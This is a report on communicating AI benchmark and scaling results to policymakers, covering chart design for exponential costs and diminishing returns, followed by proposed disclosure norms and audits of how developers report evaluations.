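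Official guides to chart design recommend putting a chart's message into words. *IPCC Visual Style Guide for WGI Authors* (Gomis and Pidcock, 2022) advises scientists who write for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose main readers are governments, to write down a figure's message in one plain sentence before designing it. It also asks them to limit each figure to two messages at most. Analysis Function's *Data visualisation* (2022) similarly suggests that UK government analysts imagine describing the chart over the phone. OpenAI's o1 charts would do badly in this test, because a caller could truthfully tell a minister that accuracy rose steadily with compute without mentioning that the compute had grown exponentially.

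The table matches the main designs to these questions. "Judgement" means that the argument for a design comes from reasoning or official advice.

| Design | Question it helps to answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Linear axis | How much was added? | Tested on students and the public |
| Log vertical axis | Where is the trend heading? | Tested, with mixed results for exact forecasts |
| Doubling time instead of growth rate | Where is the trend heading? | Tested on students, in text without charts |
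| Date of reaching a threshold | Where is the trend heading? | Tested on students, in text without charts |
| Separate scale for each power of ten | How do very different amounts compare? | Tested with bar charts, after detailed instructions |
| Labels between the powers of ten | What is the value at this point? | Judgement, with some indirect evidence |
| Linear and log panels together | What happened, and what did it cost? | Judgement, with some indirect evidence |
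| Switch between linear and log | What happened, and what did it cost? | Judgement, with some indirect evidence |
| Written multiples, such as "10 times the cost" | What does the next gain cost? | Judgement |
| Table of the cost of each gain | What does the next gain cost? | Judgement and official guidance |

### Showing what happened

Romano and colleagues want the media and government agencies to use linear charts. Their advice is sound for showing how much something grew, as long as the values are not too far apart. On a linear chart 1,000 pixels tall, a value one thousandth of the highest is one pixel high. Data that span a factor of a hundred already look cramped, and training compute has grown more than a billionfold since 2012. For ranges like that, the practical choice is between a better log axis and a different kind of scale.

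The simplest way to improve a log axis is to label more of its tick marks. Gomis and Pidcock recommend small tick marks between the main ones on log scales, but many of the students in Vilnius misread an unlabelled tick at 300 as 500. A label there would have given them the answer. Labels at 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 are almost evenly spaced on a log axis and take up little room. The Vilnius researchers added labels and gridlines for their second round of questions, but they also explained the axis, so nobody can tell how much the labels helped.

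*Lost in Magnitudes* describes two scales that depart further from the usual log axis. The first, EplusM, spaces the powers of ten evenly, as a log axis does, but spaces the numbers between them linearly. A value written as m × 10^e, with m between 1 and 10, goes at position e + (m − 1)/9. The number 55 is 5.5 × 10¹, so it goes at 1.5, halfway between 10 and 100, where most people expect it. On a log axis, 55 is about three-quarters of the way from 10 to 100. The second, Facet, gives each power of ten its own row with its own linear scale.

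The researchers tested both designs on 132 people against linear bars, log bars and an older design that repeats every bar at several scales. The bars showed invented government budgets, from tens of thousands to hundreds of billions of euros. Only EplusM and Facet beat the log chart on ratios, and they also did better when people estimated the difference between two budgets of similar size. People answered fastest with the linear chart, but on most tasks they were also least accurate with it, so a quick answer doesn't show that someone has understood a chart. The only exception was estimating the difference between budgets with very different numbers of digits. That exception matters for costs, because asking how much more a $1,000 answer costs than a $10 one is this kind of comparison.

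A briefing for ministers probably shouldn't use either of the new scales yet. Participants spent a median of more than eight minutes reading instructions and had to pass a comprehension check before they started, and few ministers will do the same for one chart. *The Science of Visual Data Communication* (Franconeri, Padilla and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on chart design and concludes that effective charts respect conventions readers already know.

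EplusM also has a problem with line charts, which the experiment did not test because it used bars. In the invented example, the score rises by 20 points with every tenfold increase in cost. The halfway point between $100 and $1,000 on this scale is $550, and by then the score has already gained about 15 of the 20 points. The line would climb quickly after each power of ten, flatten before the next one and then suddenly become ten times as steep. A reader might mistake the steep sections for three breakthroughs, even though the underlying data are smooth.

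### Showing what comes next

A log vertical axis is a reasonable choice for trends over time because people can compare growth rates by comparing slopes. The numbers printed beside the line may matter just as much as the choice of axis. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) tested different ways of describing the same growth in words, without a chart. Their participants were 459 students at Swiss universities, none in science or engineering, who answered without calculators during the first COVID-19 lockdown.

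Each student read about a country with 974 cases of a disease. Some read that cases grew by 26% a day and others that they doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Some estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated how long the country would take to reach a million cases. The correct answers were about a million cases and 30 days.

| Description of growth | Question | Median answer | Students who underestimated growth |
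|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Time to a million cases | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Time to a million cases | 30 days | 21% |

Doubling times helped with both questions, and asking about time helped even more. When the disease doubled only every eight days, the median student who knew the doubling time gave the correct answer of about 80 days. So although people might guess thirty days because it is a round number, guessing can't fully explain the results.

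The students also estimated the effects of measures that would slow the disease from the faster rate to the slower one. These measures would prevent about 985,000 cases in 30 days, but the median estimate was 8,600 among students who saw growth rates and 82,000 among those who saw doubling times. The median estimate of the time gained was 60 days in the first group and 50 days, the correct answer, in the second.

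A warning about exponential growth would probably not have helped these students much. Among those who estimated numbers of cases, more than 80% believed that other people's answers were too low, yet most gave answers that were too low themselves. Schonger and Sele conclude that communicators should change how they describe growth. A caption that does this seems more useful than one that reminds readers that people misjudge growth.

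For AI, a briefing could state METR's trend as a doubling time and then give the date when the time horizon would reach a meaningful length. A horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 would reach 160 hours, or four working weeks, in about nine months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, and in about 18 months at the older doubling time of seven months. An official can plan around "between August 2027 and May 2028, if the trend continues" more easily than around a slope. The same two doubling times give forecasts of 290 and 2,700 hours for November 2028, a range so wide that the forecasters seem to know almost nothing.

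Dates have the drawback of hiding amounts. The 17-month delay from a tenfold higher compute threshold is easy to grasp, but it doesn't show an official how much extra compute the rule would exempt.

Falling prices can be presented the same way, as halving times. A price that falls five- to tenfold a year halves roughly every four to five months. Schonger and Sele tested only growing quantities, so the advantage of halving times is an inference from their results, though a fairly safe one.

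### Showing what the next gain costs

Most of the designs above help readers understand growth. Showing diminishing returns requires a different design, because readers have to compare the differences in cost between points, and a log cost axis can show unequal differences as equal lengths.

The simplest remedy is to write "10 times the cost" between the points on the existing chart, so that readers don't have to work out the multiple from the axis labels. Readers may still not feel the difference, since the US officials in Toma and Bell's experiment responded only weakly to large multiples. Side-by-side comparisons and yearly costs per person made the officials' answers more proportionate, so a multiple should come with actual sums of money, preferably in a unit the ministry uses in its own budget.

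A table lets readers compare specific costs better than a chart does. The UK Health Security Agency's *Creating clear and accessible data visualisations* advises that plain text or a table may work better than a chart when readers need to compare specific values. The Analysis Function recommends publishing a table with a chart if readers need the numbers, a description if they need the general message, and both if they need both. With a cost table, readers also don't have to turn a position on a log chart into a number, which is the step they most often get wrong. The chart is still useful because it shows the shape of a trend better than a table does.

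Pairing a linear panel with a log panel would let readers see both the shape and the amounts. The closest evidence is an experiment by Ritchie and colleagues, in which a truncated chart misled people less when it then changed into the full one. A second view would probably also correct the impression left by a log cost axis, but truncation is a simpler distortion and the experiment used only two bars.

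The same evidence offers some support for letting readers switch an online chart between linear and log axes. However, readers who never use the switch see only the default, and the switch is lost when someone prints the chart or pastes an image of it into a briefing. It is a useful extra for analysts, but anyone writing for ministers should assume that the ministers will see one fixed image.

Some designers might put score and spending on one chart over time, with a separate vertical axis for each. The Analysis Function generally advises against such charts. Its example shows the UK employment rate (about 76% in 2022) on one axis and the unemployment rate (about 4%) on the other. A reader could conclude that employment was only about twice as high as unemployment, or that unemployment was higher than employment until 2015. A designer can make the lines cross, converge or separate by changing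 the range of either axis. The same data on AI scores and spending could therefore be drawn so that either line appears to overtake the other.

Another option is to swap the axes and put money on a linear vertical axis, so that the line climbs more and more steeply as the score improves. This makes the rising cost obvious. But Gomis and Pidcock point out that people tend to associate up with good and down with bad, and readers of AI charts have seen many lines where higher means better. Some would probably read the steep climb as a success.

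### The invented chart, redesigned for a minister

The invented model from earlier scored 20% at $1 per task, 40% at $10, 60% at $100 and 80% at $1,000. Suppose a minister is deciding how much to spend running it on 100,000 tasks a year. A chart for this decision would have a headline, two panels, a short table and a sentence about falling prices.

The headline would be "Each 20-point gain costs ten times the last one". The UK Department for Education's *Visualising data* recommends titles of ten words or fewer that state the main finding, partly because journalists can then use the chart without writing their own summary. A subtitle below the headline would give the details: "Share of benchmark tasks solved, by cost per task, one AI model, prices in December 2026". A developer could just as truthfully write "Scores rise steadily with spending", but the cost headline is better here because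 the minister has to decide what to spend.

The left panel would have a linear cost axis from $0 to $1,000, and the right panel a log axis with labels at $1, $3, $10, $30, $100, $300 and $1,000. Both would show scores from 0 to 100% at the same height, so the minister could look straight across from a point in one panel to the same point in the other. The Analysis Function considers a shared vertical scale essential in sets of small charts. The linear panel goes on the left because it shows the headline's message and English readers will probably look there first. This order is a judgement, since Ritchie and colleagues could not establish which order works better.

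In the right panel, an arrow between each pair of points would carry the label "10 times the cost". The label should be part of the image so that it stays with the chart when someone copies it. The Analysis Function tells government publishers to put titles in the text of the page, where screen readers can find them, and accepts that a copied chart may then lose its title, but it allows annotations within the image.

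Both panels would also have a vertical line marking what the ministry now pays staff per task. The Analysis Function advises designers of bar charts to include any important point on the scale, such as a policy target, and this chart would benefit from the same approach. If staff cost $200 per task, the line would cross the curve at a score of about 66%, and the minister could see that any higher score costs more than the staff do.

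The table under the panels would give the price of each gain.

| Gain in score | Extra cost per task | Extra cost for 100,000 tasks a year | Compared with the previous gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | $9 | $0.9 million | – |
| 40% to 60% | $90 | $9 million | 10 times |
| 60% to 80% | $900 | $90 million | 10 times |

The last line would read: "Prices for a given score have been falling five- to tenfold a year, so the gain from 60% to 80% may cost $90 to $180 per task by December 2027." The rate comes from Gundlach and colleagues' study of frontier models. Without that last line, the minister might reject the project for good when waiting a year would be enough.

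The chart should stop at 80%, without extending the line. Real curves flatten as they approach 100%, so the final 20 points would probably cost more than the additional $9,000 per task that readers may infer from the headline, and the model might not reach 100% at any price.

### Objections to the redesign

The linear panel hides the early data. The IPCC guide allows figures up to 18 centimetres wide, which leaves about 8 centimetres for each panel. On the linear axis, the points for $1 and $10 would overlap within the first millimetre, and the point for $100 would be only 8 millimetres from the edge. This crowding is informative for a minister considering the $1,000 option, because it shows that a score of 60% costs a tenth as much as 80%. But for a ministry that can afford only $5 per task, every option within budget would fall in less than half a millimetre. Its linear panel should run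 from $0 to perhaps $20, with a note that higher scores are available at higher prices. Hutzler and colleagues' results also suggest choosing the range with care, since forecasts were worst when a linear axis ran far above the data.

Extra panels take attention, and an official may have only a minute for the whole page. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) warns its analysts that too many charts can tire readers. Franconeri and colleagues write that people see the overall pattern of a chart quickly but are slow to compare parts of it, and that good designs avoid overloading their memory. Readers have to make this kind of slow comparison when two panels have different cost axes. If there isn't room for everything, the log panel should be cut first, because the minister's question is about money. If there is room for only one item, it should be the cost table with its headline. An adviser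 who has to forecast next year's scores would keep the log panel instead.

A cost table also dates quickly. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, the dollar figures will be two to three times too high after six months, which is a short time for a government decision. Even that forecast range may be too narrow, since the price of one ARC-AGI-1 result fell more than fiftyfold in eleven months. The column of multiples should last longer, because a general fall in prices doesn't change the ratios between the costs of successive gains. But it would go out of date if a new model had a steeper curve. If each tenfold increase in cost added 30 points instead of 20, a 20-point gain would cost about 4.6 times as much as the last one, not ten times. So the table needs a date and the model's name, and someone has to check both before the chart goes into another briefing.

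A chart can follow all this advice and still fail, because the advice comes from experiments on other topics and from designers' experience. Gomis and Pidcock caution that people's intuitions about good design don't always match what readers find easiest to understand. They suggest showing a draft to people like the intended readers, asking them what the main message is, and testing each later version on new people.

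Asking officials about cost would test the redesigned chart better than asking about its message, which they can copy from the headline. One question could be how much more per task the ministry would pay to go from 60% to 70%. The answer is about $216, since a score of 70% costs about $316. Someone who says $450 has split the $900 increase in cost evenly and missed the diminishing returns. If half the officials saw the original log chart and the other half saw the redesign, comparing their answers would show whether the extra panel and table were worth the space.

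## Reporting norms for benchmark and scaling results

The minister's chart was easy to design because its numbers were invented, but many of the numbers for real systems are missing. OpenAI published its o1 charts without figures on the compute axis, so nobody outside the company could have added a cost table.

Existing standards cover most of what a chart designer needs to know. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued that tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, must control for cost. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. The safety chapter of the code of practice published by the European Commission (2025) sets out what developers of the most advanced models should report to the EU's AI Office.

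| What to disclose | Misreading it prevents | Existing norm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per task | A more expensive test looks like a better model | *AI Agents That Matter* |
| Compute settings | The tester's limit looks like the model's limit | European Commission's code |
| Number of attempts | The best of many tries looks like a first try | McCaslin and colleagues ask for the number of runs |
| Uncertainty | Luck looks like progress | McCaslin and colleagues |
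| Tuning on the benchmark | Practice at one test looks like general ability | European Commission's code, as an example of good testing |
| All models tested | The best result looks like the usual one | European Commission's code, for tests of serious risks |
| Underlying data | A curve through a few points looks like a law | European Commission's code asks for five random samples per test |

Readers need cost more than any other item to see diminishing returns, but the two safety standards neglect it. The STREAM checklist has no question about cost. The EU code comes closest, with a request that developers describe the resources they gave their testers. The omission is understandable, because someone assessing a weapons risk mainly wants to know whether a model can do something at all. But a developer could follow both standards and still publish a chart with no prices.

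### Cost, settings and attempts

Repeated sampling can raise a score without improving the model. *AI Agents That Matter* therefore warned that unless tests controlled for cost, researchers would build extremely costly agents just to top a leaderboard. It proposed comparing agents with simple baselines and plotting accuracy against dollar cost to find the systems that no rival beats on both. Ord's later request for baselines and overlapping cost ranges is much the same.

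*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total, or a little under $2 per run. Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the runs, so readers can't safely fill in a missing data point by assuming that more compute raises the score.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) produced a whole cost curve without rerunning its security agents at each spending limit. It gave the agents a limit without telling them what it was, and the software recorded their spending throughout each run. The researchers could then calculate what the score would have been at any lower limit. This method would have been less reliable if the agents had known their budget, because they might have paced themselves.

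Readers can also use the records to calculate the average cost per solved task, which is useful but understates the cost of the last gains. At $100 per task and a score of 60%, the invented model from earlier costs about $167 per solved task. At $1,000 per task and a score of 80%, it costs $1,250. Going from the first setting to the second adds $900 per task but solves only 20 more tasks in every hundred, so each additional solution costs $4,500.

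In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how much a score depends on the token limit. They ran six models on five benchmarks with far larger limits than usual. The table shows the average gain over the usual limit. The last column converts this gain into points per tenfold increase in tokens, which is the slope, b, in the earlier formula.

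| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 |
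| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 |

The two largest gains are uncertain by about 11 points either way, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Even so, the differences between benchmarks are large enough to matter. The study raised TerminalBench's limit by only a third, so the small gain there doesn't show that a higher limit would help little.

The number of attempts and who checks them also matter. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the score by 9.3 points when the model got no feedback and by 25.2 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong. Even without feedback, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, which is closer to ordinary use, scores were lower on most benchmarks. A report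 that says only "multiple attempts" omits how many were allowed, whether the model got feedback, and which answers counted.

McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report scores as a function of compute and to compare generations of models at matched budgets. They also estimate the curve's slope at the token limit by comparing the scores at the full limit and at half of it. If a model scores 57% with half the tokens and 60% with all of them, its score is rising by 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10, points per tenfold increase in tokens. Printing that number beside the score would show readers that the model had probably not reached its ceiling.

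### Uncertainty, tuning and missing results

Miller (2024) argued in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that benchmark scores should be treated as statistical estimates. If a model attempts each of n independent questions once, a score of p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At the 95% confidence level, a score of 80% on 500 questions is therefore accurate to within about 3.5 percentage points, and a score of 50% on 12 questions to within about 28.

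Error bars also need labels. The author checklist printed in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to state which sources of variation their error bars capture, and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. With 25 repeated runs, the standard deviation is five times the standard error, so without a label, readers could take the same result to be either solid or very noisy.

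Benchmark makers have themselves often reported results poorly. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria and found that the makers of 14 had neither repeated their tests nor given any measure of uncertainty. For 17, outsiders had no easy way to rerun the published results. Developers nevertheless reported scores from good and bad benchmarks side by side, without noting the difference in quality. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, scored 5.5 out of 15 for quality, compared with 11 for the science benchmark GPQA.

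Tuning is harder for outsiders to detect. Benchmark makers can put a unique string of characters in their test data so that developers can filter it out of training, but they can't make anyone use the filter. Only the developer knows what a model was trained on and can disclose it, as OpenAI did when it said it had trained the o3 preview on public ARC-AGI puzzles. The same is true of unpublished tests, like those of the 27 private versions of Llama 4.

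The data matter even more for scaling laws, because the published line depends on choices made in fitting it, such as whether to subtract the floor on the loss. A scaling chart should come with the number of models behind it, the range of compute they cover, the full formula and how far the line runs past the largest model. The EU code barely covers this. It lists scaling laws as one example of what a developer might describe to the AI Office, if the laws suggest new ways to make models more capable.

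### How far developers follow the norms

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM checklist. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, but the reporting on any single test was much less complete. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any one test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. None of the three fully described how the testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model.

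These reports came out before STREAM, so the study measures ordinary practice rather than compliance. All three researchers had helped write the standard, but they sent their judgements to the companies for comment. They picked reports that were unusually detailed for their time, so the average report was probably worse.

The choice of test version can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of practical virology, using a version in which the model picks a single right answer. When the test's makers later ran a harder version, in which the model has to find every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A chart of the first pair of scores would have shown officials no difference between the models.

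*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit of 2026, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and covered far more than safety tests. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's output. Every result for agents lacked a description of the test plan and its limits. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them.

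Those figures may overstate how much developers leave out. The database draws on leaderboards, automatic converters and volunteers, so it could list a setting as missing even if a company mentioned it on page 80 of a report. But an adviser with only an hour to read would probably miss it too. The same audit found that 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so readers usually have no second result for comparison. The researchers could compare scores from several organisations on the same measure in 181 cases, and in about half of these the scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold.

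Academic papers have a different weakness, which tends to make AI look worse than it is. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of testing, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best available on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That gap partly reflects guesses about when the tests took place. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the gap was 3.52 points.

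Companies' promises to share test results are uneven. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies on these commitments, and the scores ranged from 0% to 77%. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Gringras and Salahshoor also note that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 over its last two releases.

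### What the EU code adds

The EU code asks for much more than companies usually publish. Developers who sign it agree to give the AI Office all test results relevant to serious risks and to explain how they ran and scored each test. They must also show how scores compare across model versions and settings and, where applicable, with human performance. The compute they use in testing must match what a realistic attacker could use, and they may have to update the report if the model later gets much more inference compute.

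However, most of this goes only to the AI Office, which receives the report without redactions except where national security law requires them. The public gets a summary only to the extent that one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. A member state's finance minister or a parliamentary researcher may therefore see no more than a journalist does.

The German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE* (2026) compared 39 models, 18 of them from companies that had signed the code, and found that signatories were no more open about training data or computational costs than other developers. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) explains that the benchmark looked for public answers to 21 questions based on the code's documentation form. This is a demanding test, since the code only encourages developers to consider making this information public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency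 Index* (2025) judged the code's effect on transparency minimal so far, but noted that penalties did not yet apply.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). The audits described here were done too early to measure the effect of these powers.

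Staffing may limit enforcement of the EU AI Act. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100, in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

### A minimum set for officials

The seven lines below cover every item in the first table and, unlike any of these checklists, would fit under a chart in a briefing. The example uses the invented model from earlier and assumes a benchmark of 500 tasks.

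| Line | Example |
|---|---|
| Model, tester and date | Model A, tested by its developer, December 2026 |
| Score | 80% of 500 tasks, accurate to about 3.5 points either way |
| Cost | $1,000 per task; at $100 per task, the score was 60% |
| Limits | Up to 20 million tokens; one answer per task |
| Practice on the test | Not disclosed |
| Other results | The developer tested four versions and reports the best |
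| Data | Results for every task are public |

The cost line matters most because it gives a second score at a tenth of the cost, which shows the diminishing returns without requiring a chart or any knowledge of logarithms. A tester who has kept spending records can usually calculate it from the original runs at no extra cost.

For a scaling law, the cost line would instead give the improvement from ten times the compute, and the limits line would show how far the forecast goes beyond the data. An official who reads "Based on 40 models; the forecast assumes 100 times more compute than the largest of them" can see that the right-hand end of the line is a guess.

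"Not disclosed" should be an acceptable entry, so that the person writing the briefing can complete the list without the developer's help and readers can see what is missing. The *Evaluation Cards* website similarly shows readers what is missing without grading the developer.

### Who could require it

Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journal editors enforce a 13-item reporting checklist and that research funders make grants conditional on disclosure. This could improve the academic literature, but companies announce most of their results in blog posts and model reports, which journal editors don't review.

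Organisations that run benchmarks have more influence over companies, which want a place on the leaderboard. ARC Prize already publishes a cost beside each score. Other evaluators could refuse to list a result without a cost, though a company that dislikes the rule can advertise a different benchmark.

Government institutes are probably the best place to start. They already write for officials and could add the seven lines to their publications without waiting for a law. This would also fix omissions like the Federal Reserve's, which left the confidence intervals out of its table of METR's results. Public buyers could ask for the same information before they sign a contract, and *BetterBench* suggests government contracts as one route. The German benchmark is a step in that direction, since it scores suppliers on openness as well as performance.

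Legislatures can compel disclosure from companies that ignore requests from everyone else. Members of the US House introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Its full title, as given in the references of *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), includes "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting". A law would do better to require disclosure in general terms and let an institute decide exactly what companies must report. A list written in 2023 would hardly have mentioned inference compute, which now accounts for some of the largest differences between scores.

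### Secrets, burdens and unread numbers

Companies may reply that their costs are trade secrets. This argument is weak for a released model, since anyone can multiply the number of tokens by the public price. Training compute is more sensitive, but a chart can show diminishing returns without absolute amounts. If OpenAI had labelled the axis of its o1 charts 1×, 10× and 100×, readers could have seen how much more compute each gain required without learning how much OpenAI had used.

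When a detail is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly proposes a public summary with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair. Both proposals work only if readers trust the third party and the developer cannot choose a friendly one.

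The burden on small research groups is a better objection, at least to the more ambitious standards. On SWE-Bench Pro alone, the AI Security Institute allowed each model up to 30 billion tokens (100 tasks, ten runs each, 30 million tokens per run). Few university groups could afford that. But the minimum set only requires them to state the budget they used, not to test at higher budgets. They can also calculate a margin of error from a single run over many questions. The EU code allows small and medium-sized companies to comply in simpler ways.

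Changing prices complicate cost reporting but don't justify withholding costs. The estimated price of the o3 preview's expensive run rose tenfold and then mostly fell back, though the run itself hadn't changed. Publishing the number of tokens along with the price and its date would let anyone recalculate the cost later. Token counts can't replace dollar figures, because a token from a large model may cost many times as much as one from a small model. For models sold by several companies, evaluators also need a rule about whose price to use; *Beyond Success Rate* averaged the prices of three.

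The hardest problem is that officials may not read the numbers. In interviews, policy specialists told Reuel and colleagues that people in policy have little time to piece together technical details. The *Evaluation Cards* site therefore opens with a plain-language view, which replaces a list of missing settings with the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Interviewees liked this view, but the researchers have not yet tested systematically whether it improves understanding. It may not, since participants in Correll's experiment who typed in the exact values of truncated bars still overrated the change.

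Disclosure can still help an official who never reads the small print, if someone else does. Viewers caught the misdrawn bars at the GPT-5 launch because the true scores were printed on them. An adviser who has to write "not disclosed" beside the cost of a striking result may look for the figure or leave the chart out.
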